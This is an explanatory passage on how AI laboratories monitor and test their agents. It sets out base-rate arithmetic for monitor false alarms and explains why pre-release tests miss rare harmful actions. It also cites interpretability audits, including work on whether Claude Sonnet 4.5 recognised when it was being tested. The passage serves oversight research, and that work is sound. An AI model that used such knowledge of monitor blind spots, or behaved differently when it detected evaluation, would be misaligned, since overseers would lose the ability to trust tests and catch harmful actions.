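When harmful actions are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if it wrongly flags only a small share of harmless actions. Suppose a laboratory's agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would raise about 10,100 alarms, of which only 90 would be correct. If it wrongly flagged only 0.01% of the harmless actions, it would raise about 190 alarms, and nearly half would be correct. The laboratory therefore has to measure false alarms on ordinary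 traffic, because a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless actions would hide the problem.

Tests before release, by contrast, can miss rare harmful actions. At the same rate of one harmful action in 10,000, a test of 1,000 ordinary tasks with one action each has a 90% chance of finding none. Testers can improve their chances by concentrating on situations where harm is more likely, but they may not think of the right ones. A model that passes its tests can still take 100 harmful actions on its first day, so it still needs a monitor. The tests are also necessary because some actions do their damage before anyone can respond to an alarm.

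Laboratories can also use a model's internal activity to assess the model as a whole. Orgad and colleagues mention that Anthropic analysed Claude's internal activity during a safety audit. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* also cites Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised when it was being tested, which affects how far a laboratory can rely on test results before release.

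A simpler tool can be the better choice. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how researchers mapped millions of concepts inside language models but found that the maps generally did no better than simpler methods at practical jobs such as detecting lies. A laboratory should therefore compare any new monitor with a simple probe and with a second model that only reads the output.

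Each kind of evidence can improve the other. A harmful action that a monitor catches can become a test case for the next model, and a weakness that testers find before release can show where to lower the monitor's alarm threshold.
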